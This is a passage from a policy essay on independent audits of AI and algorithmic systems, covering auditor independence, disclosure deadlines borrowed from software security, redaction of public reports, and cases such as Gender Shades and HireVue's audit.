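Many people with the knowledge to audit AI systems have worked in the industry. Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). That experience helps him know what an auditor should look for, but it could also make him too friendly or too hostile to his former employer.

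Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A wait before joining the developer makes it less likely that an auditor will write a favorable report in the hope of a job offer. A wait before joining the auditor stops former employees from judging decisions they helped to make. Neither wait affects friendships formed during the audit. Long waits would also exclude many of the few people who understand these systems, so it might be better to bar former employees only from auditing the company they left.

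Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests psychologically cannot remain impartial. Their own result is more hopeful, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the rules changed. But pollution auditors who visit for three days a year have little chance to become close to anyone. A bonus for accuracy may have less effect on auditors who spend months in an AI company's offices.

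The academics who worked with Meta dealt with their closeness to its researchers by keeping some tasks separate. They had come to trust the researchers after years of working together, and both groups wanted to coordinate their answers to journalists. But the academics hired their own press team and refused to meet Meta's. When Meta wanted to publish a statement by its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, before the papers came out, the academics objected and Meta held it back. Some of the academics were long-standing critics of the company. An audit team could go further by having colleagues who had never met the developer's staff review the evidence before the team settled its conclusions.

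**Declared interests** help readers judge how sceptical to be, though they don't remove any pressure on the auditors. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard template for reporting on AI audits, describes auditors' independence as a persistent concern and notes that scientists have long recognised the value of disclosing conflicts of interest. A useful declaration would include more than the fee. If the chatbot's auditors disclosed that the developer had provided 60 per cent of their income for three years, or that the lead auditor used to work there, readers would learn much more than from the word "independent".

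### The power to say no

None of these remedies gives a voluntary auditor a right of access. METR acknowledged in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* that its capacity for such work would depend partly on whether AI companies were keen to work with it and gave it the necessary access. Even an auditor with its own money, no friends at the company and a strict overseer has a reason to avoid offending the company if the company can decline to invite it back.

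This pressure also affects what auditors choose to examine. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that an evaluator's level of access shapes its whole method. An auditor who expects to be refused access may never ask for it, leaving no refusal to report.

Some researchers work without a company's cooperation, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study of the social network X. They altered the feeds of 1,256 American users in real time during the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. They found that the amount of hostile political content in a feed affected how users felt about the opposing party. X had no say in the experiment's design or timing, but the researchers, like others who work uninvited, had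 no inside access to the company.

The two kinds of research can protect each other. If the chatbot's developer knows that outsiders can also test the public version, it gains less by turning the university team away. The team can also compare its results with the outsiders'. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* goes further, arguing that science cannot depend on the whims of its subjects at all. But to answer questions about a company's data, records and decisions, researchers need either the company's permission or a law that compels it to give them access.

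## Who learns of the findings first, and how long may the public wait?

Staged disclosure gives the developer time to check a finding and repair the product before the public hears about it, but the product may keep harming people in the meantime.

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that sorts job applications, and its auditors discover that the tool wrongly rejects 20 applicants a day because it marks people down for any gap in employment, including time spent raising children or recovering from illness. If the tool keeps running while the auditors hold back their report, 600 people lose a fair chance at a job during a 30-day delay, and 1,800 do during a 90-day delay.

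### Where the waiting period comes from

Auditors borrowed the waiting period from computer security. CERT/CC (2000), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the software's maker had a fix ready, and it still follows this rule. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that without responsible publication, people who discover flaws often feel they must announce them to force the maker to act.

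Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline for companies to repair a flaw before the team publishes it. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let each company choose the publication date. Many repairs took over six months and some never came, as Google Project Zero (2019) recalls on a page it has since updated. Of 1,927 flaws that came under the deadline between February 2015 and July 2025, companies repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a repair. These are the team's own figures, and the deadline may not be the only reason companies became quicker.

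In software, researchers delay disclosing a flaw to make it harder for attackers to use it before there is a repair. They set a deadline to limit how long users are exposed to attackers who discover the same flaw by themselves.

### Why ethical faults are different

Publishing the finding that the hiring tool penalises employment gaps would mostly help job applicants, who could explain a gap in a covering letter or ask for a person to read their application. It would also help employers, who could stop using the tool. Nobody could use the finding to attack applicants, so secrecy would mainly protect the developer's reputation.

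Some ethical faults do interest attackers. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. Earlier publication could have shown others how to extract people's personal details, so the case for delaying disclosure of software flaws applied here too.

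Ethical faults can also be harder to repair. Cattell and colleagues contrast machine-learning models with ordinary software, where the remedy is usually clear. A biased model may need retraining, a different design or a different purpose. If the hiring tool cannot tell good applicants from bad ones without penalising gaps, no remediation window will be long enough. The company then has to decide whether to keep selling it, and that decision should take less than 90 days.

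Findings are also hard to prove. Any model makes some mistakes, so one wrongly rejected applicant shows very little. Auditors need enough fairly chosen cases to show a pattern. Cattell and colleagues worry that a critic may generalise from a biased sample, and that a company may dismiss a valid complaint with statistics that nobody outside can check. They propose an independent panel that could examine the company's confidential data and settle the dispute.

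In a cooperative audit, the auditors may already have seen those data, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss their finding. The two sides could still disagree about how much unequal treatment is too much. A panel would be useful for resolving that disagreement, provided the deadline kept running while it deliberated.

Their proposal also has a weakness. The panel would judge each complaint against the developer's own description of what the model is for, and the developer could exclude known problems that it doesn't expect to solve within a year. The hiring company could therefore list "penalises employment gaps" as a known limitation and avoid having to fix it. But it would have to do so publicly, which might deter employers from buying the tool.

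### From the first warning to the follow-up

A full sequence has eight steps: an urgent warning, a private report, a remediation window, a correction of factual errors, a retest, a public report, the developer's response and a follow-up.

The hiring tool's auditors can give the urgent warning before they finish the audit, perhaps by phoning the company on the day they confirm the fault. The company can then switch the tool off or have people read the rejected applications. But the auditors should save their evidence before they warn the company, because it could also alter its records, or quietly change the tool and deny that anything was wrong. Customers usually cannot see which version of an online model they are using, and nobody can reproduce the fault once the company has replaced that version.

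The private report sets out the evidence and the probable cause. It lets the company start fixing the problem without revealing its secrets to competitors. If only the team that built the tool receives the report, they may suppress it, so the auditors should also send it to someone senior outside the team.

The remediation window gives the company time to fix a fault and check that the fix doesn't create a new problem. Pymetrics' contract allowed 30 days. A company can waste the window on preparing publicity, or keep asking for more time. It can also keep signing up customers who don't know about the fault.

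During the window, the company can correct factual errors in the draft. This protects readers from mistakes like those the Copenhagen assessors made about Corti's technology. But a company that wants to delay publication may send many corrections on the last day, or present objections to the tone as factual errors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a time limit for corrections and publishing any unresolved disagreement alongside the findings. CERT/CC already does something similar for software, and posts companies' statements even when they contradict its own assessment.

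Next the auditors retest the tool, using new applications as well as the old ones in case the company has corrected only the examples it saw. If publication depended on the retest, the company could hold up the report by delaying the repaired version. The contract should therefore let the auditors publish on time, with a note in the report that they have not yet been able to check the repair.

Applicants, employers and regulators finally learn what the auditors found when the public report comes out. The company may publish a flattering account the day before, and the auditors may rush out a dramatic claim to attract attention. Both risks are lower if the two sides agree on a release date and neither speaks to the press before it.

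In its response, the developer should say which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. For each one it accepts, it should say who will carry it out and by when, because a promise to "strengthen our processes" without names and dates doesn't commit the company to anything. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also want regular progress reports.

In the follow-up, the auditors check whether the company kept its promises. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the test cases and rerunning them periodically, because a fault that disappears in one version of a model may return in the next. If the auditors' access ended with the audit, they may not learn that a fault has returned until someone commissions another audit. They should also check what happened to the people the tool had already rejected, because repairing the tool doesn't help them unless the employers reconsider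 their applications.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known case of advance notice about an ethical fault is Gender Shades, an audit of three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested the systems on more than 1,200 photographs of politicians. A dermatologic surgeon helped classify the skin tones, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*. All three systems were least accurate on darker-skinned women. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* reports that Microsoft's system made no errors on lighter-skinned men and IBM's got 0.3 per cent of them wrong.

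Gender Shades audited commercial systems without the developers' cooperation, using only the access that any customer could buy. But the researchers notified the companies before the public, much as security researchers do. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, without the companies' names, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The public learned the names 52 days later, on 9 February 2018.

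None of the companies had released a new version by then. IBM did so 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. If the researchers had waited for all three, the public would have learned of the problem more than four months later than it did.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

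| System | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies improved most on the group that the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The audit very likely had some effect. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence of this, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also had not chosen the companies at random.

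The study also cannot separate the effect of the private notice from the effect of the publicity, because all three companies received both and knew from the start that the findings would be published. It therefore offers no support for private reports that are never published.

Amazon's later results add some evidence that publicly naming companies works. *Actionable Auditing* had named Amazon, which then released an updated version of its system. *Saving Face* (2020) tested that system on photographs of celebrities and found a gap of 0.5 percentage points between the groups it classified best and worst. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which neither of the two earlier audits had covered. Because the photographs differed from those used before, the change in Amazon's figures doesn't reliably measure its progress.

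*Saving Face* also found that Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other tasks. The companies may have fixed only what the auditors had tested publicly. Someone retesting the hiring tool should therefore check whether it has stopped penalising employment gaps but still penalises part-time work.

IBM's case shows why the auditors should do the retest themselves. IBM reported that its new system made errors on 3.46 per cent of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found almost 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers its system gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. Microsoft's claim was closer to the retest result. It said that more varied training data and a better classifier had cut errors on darker skin by up to 20 times, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. The retest found a roughly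 14-fold drop for darker-skinned women.

### Telling everyone who needs to know

The hiring company may have built its tool on another company's language model, and other products built on the same model may share the fault. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised this problem at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He said that people who test ordinary software have rules about whom to tell and when, but that his own reporting of AI flaws was ad hoc. He did not know whether to tell only the model's developer or every company using it.

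*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would distribute reports by subject. Meta could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity. The centres would use a standard form, and researchers who followed the rules in good faith would have legal protection.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *FLARE-AI*, a system for reporting flaws in AI. They first examined 12 existing reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Only two of the forms included a question about whether the sender had gone public or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to handle first. FLARE-AI has one form with six compulsory questions, and it accepts reports of ethical faults as well as security flaws.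 The sender chooses the recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and public databases.

This would save auditors a lot of duplicate paperwork, but it cannot force recipients to act. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it speeds up repairs. Auditors bound by a non-disclosure agreement could not use it without the developer's permission, so their contract should say which other companies they may warn.

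The public can learn that a report exists before learning its contents. In a trial announced by Willis (2025), Project Zero began publishing the name of the company and product and the date the deadline would expire within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gave no technical details. Willis argued that nobody should be alarmed to hear that software has a flaw.

A similar notice about a hiring tool would do more damage, because readers might assume discrimination before the company had a chance to reply. Auditors can avoid this by announcing the publication date when the audit begins. The date reveals nothing about the findings, because nobody knows them yet, and outsiders will notice if it passes without a report.

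### Shorter and longer deadlines

Security researchers are shortening their disclosure deadlines because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out how to exploit a flaw almost as soon as they see the fix. Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, 2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's 90-day window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others.

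The hiring tool has no attackers, so this reasoning doesn't carry over directly. But a company that gives others 30 days to deal with a serious flaw would find it awkward to ask its own auditors for 90. Although retraining a model may well take longer than correcting a few lines of code, switching off a harmful feature does not.

The length of the window should depend mainly on whether the harm is continuing. Google Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw against people. The hiring tool is more like a flaw of this kind because it hurts people every day, and even in a seven-day window it would harm 140 applicants.

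The contract could set a wait of seven days before public disclosure if the tool keeps running unchanged, and 30 days or more if the company suspends it or has people review every rejection. The company would then have a reason to stop the harm before it finishes repairing the tool. Suspension can still harm applicants, since a hurried manager may be just as likely to reject people with employment gaps. The auditors should ask what will replace the tool before they conclude that applicants are safe.

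An extension is reasonable when early publication would endanger people, as with a chatbot that can leak private data, or when several companies must make a change together. A product launch or a share sale does not justify one. CERT/CC allows more time for changes to technical standards or the core of an operating system. Google's Project Zero grants its 14-day grace period only to companies that commit to delivering a fix within it. Apart from these grace periods, it had extended the deadline in just 10 of 2,103 cases, once to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors.

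The waiting period should end if the company refuses to fix the problem. Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw when a company says it will not repair it. If the hiring company replied on day 10 that penalising employment gaps was a legitimate business choice, holding the report until day 90 would deny another 1,600 people a fair chance and achieve nothing.

### When the developer does nothing

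Auditors need someone else to report to if the developer ignores a serious finding before the publication date. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that auditors report first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. The senior employee may play the problem down or lack the power to fix it. A board can help only if it is independent of the managers and able to overrule them. The possibility of a report to the government may discourage companies from volunteering for an audit.

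They don't specify what should trigger each move, but a contract can set deadlines. For the hiring tool, the auditors might go to the board if the company had not acted within two working days of the urgent warning, and to the employment discrimination regulator a week later. They should be free to go straight to the regulator if they find evidence of a crime or a threat to someone's life, or if the board knew about the fault and hid it.

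The employers who use the tool should also hear early, because they can stop using it the same day and may be legally responsible for whom they reject. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected organisations before publication, because it has seen early sharing cause leaks and slow repairs, but a leak matters less when no attacker can benefit from it. A non-disclosure agreement would normally forbid the auditors to contact the developer's customers, so the auditors need an explicit exception.

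Whistleblowing is for cases where these official routes fail. An audit firm may keep quiet because it hopes for another contract, and then one of its employees may be the only person willing to speak. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want such people to be able to go to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. They admit that it is hard to define what a whistleblower may reveal. A whistleblower also takes a serious risk and may hold only part of the evidence, so audits should not depend on whistleblowers.

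A regulator may have no power to help if the fault is unethical but legal. In that case the auditors' main leverage is the publication date, and the developer should not be able to change it without their consent.

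## What may be left out of the public report?

When the publication date arrives, the auditors still have to decide how much to publish. In the benefits chatbot case, the university team now has evidence of the unequal advice about appeals, its cause and what the manager knew. The developer may have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private, but seldom the conclusions.

### Four levels of disclosure

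Charnock and colleagues, writing about embedded assessments at leading AI companies, distinguish four levels of public disclosure: no information, a statement that a review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. The same choices arise in any cooperative audit.

If the auditors publish nothing, the developer avoids bad publicity and the risk of exposing its secrets, so it may be more willing to give auditors access. Claimants benefit only if the developer fixes the chatbot without public pressure. Until then, they don't know that they should get advice about appeals elsewhere. Other researchers may spend months looking for a fault that the auditors have already found.

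A statement that a review occurred names the developer and gives the audit's purpose and dates. The developer can use it to show, at little risk, that it allowed outside review, and researchers can learn from it that there are findings to ask about. It may be worse for claimants than no statement, because the welfare office could assume that a chatbot audited by a university must have passed. If the developer used an exit clause to block the findings, the public would get only this statement.

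In a summary report, the auditors describe the scope, main findings, their access, the limitations and their recommendations. Claimants would learn that the advice about appeals is unreliable, and the developer would have only a short text to check for secrets. A standard rating could help buyers compare products if the audits had similar scopes and methods. But researchers could not examine the evidence, and the two sides may argue about what to include. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to leave out near misses. For example, the company's checks might fail to catch that a new version tells everyone they have no right to appeal, and an engineer might notice only by chance, an hour before the update, so that nobody is harmed.

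A detailed report adds the methods, the evidence, the open questions and the main terms of the contract. Researchers can then repeat the tests on other chatbots, and claimants' advocates can judge whether the developer's proposed repair is adequate. But the developer has more text to check, which may delay publication, and the report is more likely to expose a weakness. Some developers will refuse an audit on these terms. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless recommend detailed reports at least every three months for continuous assessments. The case for detail is also strong in a one-off audit of unequal treatment, because a company can easily dismiss the finding if outsiders cannot see how many conversations the auditors compared.

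### Grounds for redaction

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to admitting embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he would let a developer redact information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable.

Security is the easiest reason to defend for leaving something out. If a series of questions makes the chatbot reveal another claimant's details, publishing the questions would help thieves. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to withhold such methods from the public but still describe the test in general terms. If the test questions are dangerous, evaluators can explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps add harmless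 invented examples. The chatbot's auditors could therefore report that the leak exists, how often their attempts succeeded and what kind of data came out. Once the developer has repaired the leak, the reason for secrecy is much weaker, so the auditors should set a date for reconsidering the redaction.

Commercial secrets need a tighter definition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A developer has a better case for removing such details from a public report than for hiding them from the auditors. But bad news also drives customers away, and a broad enough definition of "commercially sensitive" would cover every unfavourable finding. The contract could prevent this by limiting the term to information that a competitor could copy, such as the chatbot's method of cleaning transcripts. The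 chatbot's failure rate would not qualify, even if a competitor quoted it in an advertisement.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A developer that published its lawyer's memo on discrimination claims might lose the right to withhold it in court, so the developer can reasonably ask the auditors not to quote it. But in American law, privilege covers the communication, not the underlying facts. If an early test revealed a fault in the system, the developer cannot make the result privileged by sending it to a lawyer. The auditors can report the test and leave out the lawyer's opinion of it.

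The report can leave out personal information, including details that could identify someone without a name. In a small town, neighbours might recognise a claimant with a rare illness and five children. Instead of the real conversation, the auditors could publish an invented one that shows the same fault, clearly labelled as invented. They could also write that "management" knew about the fault without naming the manager, unless the person's seniority matters to the finding. The report can also leave out confidential information about other companies, such as the price the developer pays a supplier, but the auditors should disclose if a supplier refused to explain where its data came from.

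Auditors may also leave out some of their test questions. If they publish all the questions, developers may train future models on them, and good scores will then mean very little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for privacy on both sides, partly to protect evaluators' private test sets. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large share of their questions. Withholding them could also hide a badly designed test, so auditors should publish some examples and let another qualified team inspect the rest.

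### When the secret is the fault

Auditors find it hardest to separate secrets from unfavourable findings when the same fact is both. Suppose the developer trained the chatbot on recordings of the helpline's callers without their consent. The developer claims that the recordings are its main advantage over competitors and asks the auditors to remove every mention of them.

Auditors can keep much of a developer's valuable information out of the public report. Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo Research, note that some kinds of training data are sensitive mainly when a developer shares them in bulk. If a developer trained a system on private calls without consent, the public needs to know that, but the report can leave out the recordings, the number of hours of audio and the method of turning speech into training examples.

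The developer might accept that sentence but want to leave out the helpline's name, since a competitor could approach the same helpline. The name should stay in, because without it former callers cannot find out whether the developer used their conversations or ask it to stop. A competitor that copied the idea would need the callers' consent, and going ahead without it would repeat the wrong. The callers' interest in knowing what happened to their conversations outweighs a company's interest in keeping such an advantage.

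The conflict can be harder when auditors find a security flaw. If anyone who types a claimant's reference number into the chatbot receives that person's home address, the auditors can hardly describe the flaw without explaining how to exploit it. They could publish a warning that the chatbot does not keep personal data safe, and add the explanation after the repair. If the developer refuses to repair the flaw or suspend the chatbot, the auditors should tell the regulator everything but still leave the explanation out of the public report.

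The auditors and the developer also need a way to settle disputes about redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration, or a decision by a standard-setting body once one exists. The developer should have to give a reason, by a fixed date, for each passage it wants to remove. If the arbitrator needs longer, the auditors can publish the rest on time, mark where the disputed passage was removed, and restore it if they win. These rules would restrict redaction much more than OpenAI's agreement for a 2026 investigation, which let the company redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

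### What a materiality statement has to say

Charnock and colleagues want auditors to state whether redactions are material to their conclusions. Simply saying that they are not material is of little use. For example, auditors might remove the only table that compares the advice given to fluent and less fluent writers. Their conclusion would stay the same because they have seen the table, but readers would have to take that conclusion on trust. The auditors could truthfully write that the redaction "does not change our conclusions" and still mislead readers about how much evidence is left in the report.

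A useful statement gives the type of information removed, the reason, who asked for the removal and which conclusions depend on the missing text. For the chatbot, it might read:

> At the developer's request, the auditors removed two paragraphs about how the developer filters training data, because a competitor could copy the method. The auditors accept this reason. The paragraphs contain most of the evidence for conclusion 4, that the filtering made the fault worse, so readers will have to take that conclusion on trust. Conclusions 1 to 3 do not depend on the missing text.

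The auditors should also consider the redactions together, since a conclusion that is still supported after any one small cut may lose most of its support after ten. They should mark each cut in the text. If a mark would reveal the secret, they can at least state how many cuts are unmarked. METR did not mark every omission in its 2026 report on risks at four AI companies, though it told readers that some context was missing.

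A second organisation can check whether the redactions are justified if it sees both the full and public versions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its own risk assessment of a model, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions in the public version. An auditor's report could be reviewed in a similar way, which would help when the auditor may have agreed to cuts too easily because it hopes for more work from the developer.

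### Different versions for different readers

Information that is too sensitive to publish may still be essential to people who can act on it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

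In the chatbot's case, the board would read the manager's emails and the complete analysis of the training data. A regulator might need the original test conversations to decide whether the unequal advice was unlawful. The auditors could leave all of this material out of the public report, as long as they disclosed that the advice was unequal and that management knew.

Letting the company write the summary is the weakest part of this plan. The company could write a summary that is accurate in every sentence but mentions the failure about appeals in the last line, after a page of praise. Auditors who want to keep a good relationship with the company may accept it as fair. It would be safer for the auditors to write the summary, as Charnock and colleagues propose. A rule against giving clients an edited report, like the one in the pymetrics contract, would also help.

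Versions of the report can contain different amounts of evidence, but they should reach the same conclusions. If the board reads that a chatbot treats less fluent claimants unfairly and the public reads that it has "opportunities to improve language support", the auditors have misled the public, even if every redaction was justified.

Private versions of the report have limits too. A board that already knew about the fault may not act on a fuller account of it. A report given to a government may become public through a freedom-of-information request. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract specify which government body could receive a largely unredacted report, in what circumstances, and what the auditors would still remove.

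Claimants need a version they can understand. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises that non-specialists should be able to follow the key elements of an evaluation report. For the chatbot, the claimants' version could be one page, in the languages they speak, telling them to check with a person any advice it gives about appeals.

### A minimum for every public report

Every public report should include the information readers need to understand what its conclusion means. ISED's minimum covers the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact system tested, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues add what the auditors excluded and why, including any denial of access. Charnock and colleagues add contract terms that restricted the auditors. The table combines these into nine items, with invented entries for the chatbot.

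| Item | What the auditors might report |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The developer's promise of equally full advice, however well claimants write English |
| Scope | Written questions about entitlement, forms and appeals |
| Exclusions | Whether the welfare office should use a chatbot at all, which the developer declined to include |
| Access refused | The helpline recordings; the developer cited callers' privacy and offered 200 transcripts without names |
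| Dates and version | Tests from 3 to 28 March on version 2.1; no tests of version 2.2, released on 10 April |
| Payment | £80,000, all received before the auditors delivered their findings; no other income from the developer in the past three years |
| Contract terms | 30 days to correct errors; redaction on four stated grounds; no right to block publication |
| Redactions | Two paragraphs on filtering training data, which contain most of the evidence for conclusion 4 |
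| Unresolved disagreements | The developer considers the remaining gap in advice acceptable; the auditors do not |

None of these entries gives a competitor anything to copy. Brundage and colleagues warn that details of an audit's scope are often unsuitable for publication, but they still want the public to get a summary of the scope. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and they want the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The chatbot's auditors should therefore warn readers not to rely on the report for version 2.2.

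The findings need a measure of uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which questions the evaluators chose, runs from 74 to 89 per cent. Suppose the chatbot gave full advice to 83 of 100 fluent writers and 75 of 100 less fluent ones. The range for the less fluent writers would be about 66 to 82 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the auditors published only the two scores, readers might infer discrimination that the test had not established.

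### What auditors publish in practice

The pymetrics auditors came close to this minimum. Together, their report and the contract that Wilson posted give the criterion, the exclusions, the payment and the publication terms, and show that the auditors removed a section at the company's request. The AstraZeneca audit, which an unnamed firm carried out for decision-makers inside the company, is at the other extreme.

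The interviews in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* suggest that the AstraZeneca case is more typical. Schiff and colleagues approached 100 auditors between April and August 2022 and interviewed 34, who worked for 23 organisations. Eighteen of those organisations audited other companies, and five audited themselves. The auditors wrote a technical report for almost every audit, but almost entirely for readers inside the audited company. Publishing anything outside the company was "mostly hypothetical", and the auditors did not decide whether to publish.

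One American auditor suggested writing a report for internal use and then editing it for the company's website or for use as a "sweetener for regulators". This would let the company choose its audience and message after seeing the results, when it should choose them beforehand. It could then publish a good report and withhold a bad one.

The auditors' business interests explain some of the secrecy. Many combined auditing with consulting and hoped for further work from the same client. Several had no specific measure of success and, when asked, often mentioned clients acting on their recommendations, which an auditor can achieve with a private report. Schiff and colleagues also point to an older tradition of business ethics audits, which companies often keep private because their purpose is to improve employees' behaviour rather than inform the public.

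These interviews are more than four years old and covered only people in the private sector, largely leaving out academics and journalists, who are more likely to publish. Even so, reporting practices were still unsettled in 2026. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers and outside evaluators sometimes did not even disclose the evaluators' names. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

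METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to review the company's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR then published its view that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

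## What can outsiders conclude from a report the developer could have withheld?

If a developer can block reports it dislikes, the public will mostly see favourable ones. A favourable report then deserves less trust than it would if every report were published, and the absence of a report may be a warning sign. With HireVue's audit, readers also had to check the company's account against the auditors' own.

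### HireVue and its audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and rank job applicants. In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited one use of it, a set of ready-made tests for early-career applicants. Applicants answered questions on video and played games, and the software scored them on up to eight qualities, such as adaptability. The employer interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

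According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, one of its clients, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants, and asked each how the tests could fail. The auditors agreed with HireVue on the most pressing concerns, read its documents on how it built and tested its models, and listed the repairs HireVue planned. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that they did not look at the code or the training data.

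HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a person to score because the answers contained too little to analyse. The audit led to the discovery that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by having the software score short answers too, which eliminated the difference in rates. ORCAA did not report whether this change raised or lowered the scores of applicants who gave short answers.

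ORCAA concluded that the tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that the audit was not comprehensive, that it had not covered the tests HireVue built for individual clients, and that it had relied on HireVue's account of the progress of the repairs. The case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business, because ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging one.

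HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a press release on 12 January, quoting the favourable conclusion and calling the case "representative". At first, people who wanted to check this against the report had to sign a legal agreement, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. By April 2022 they could download the report from HireVue's website, as HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) noted.

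In the same press release, HireVue announced that it had stopped using video images to score applicants in its new tests. The company described this as a separate decision, and ORCAA confirmed that the change had begun before the audit. But the headline of Fortune's article, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, linked the change to the audit, and readers could easily have credited the audit with it. The article praised HireVue as an example to other businesses.

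Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit and caring more about favourable press than examining itself. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA neither analysed HireVue's data nor tested its models. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, called the report thoughtful but told The Markup that HireVue had turned it into marketing material.

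HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied the charge of mischaracterisation. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case. HireVue also pointed out that it had published the report and that its press release had specified which tests the audit covered. These are reasonable replies to the complaint about scope, but they don't justify the word "representative". Zuloaga defended the word by saying that the case overlapped substantially with the tests most applicants took. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she could not comment.

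Critics call this sort of publicity audit-washing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term for inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, that give false assurance about problematic or illegal practices. Its examples include a privacy assessment that Google submitted to an American regulator. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the period it covered.

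The HireVue case is milder, because ORCAA stated the limits of its work and HireVue let people read them. The false assurance came mostly from HireVue's summary. But outsiders could not know whether HireVue would have published a damning report.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem between sellers and buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number of apples in a box but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer will expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box.

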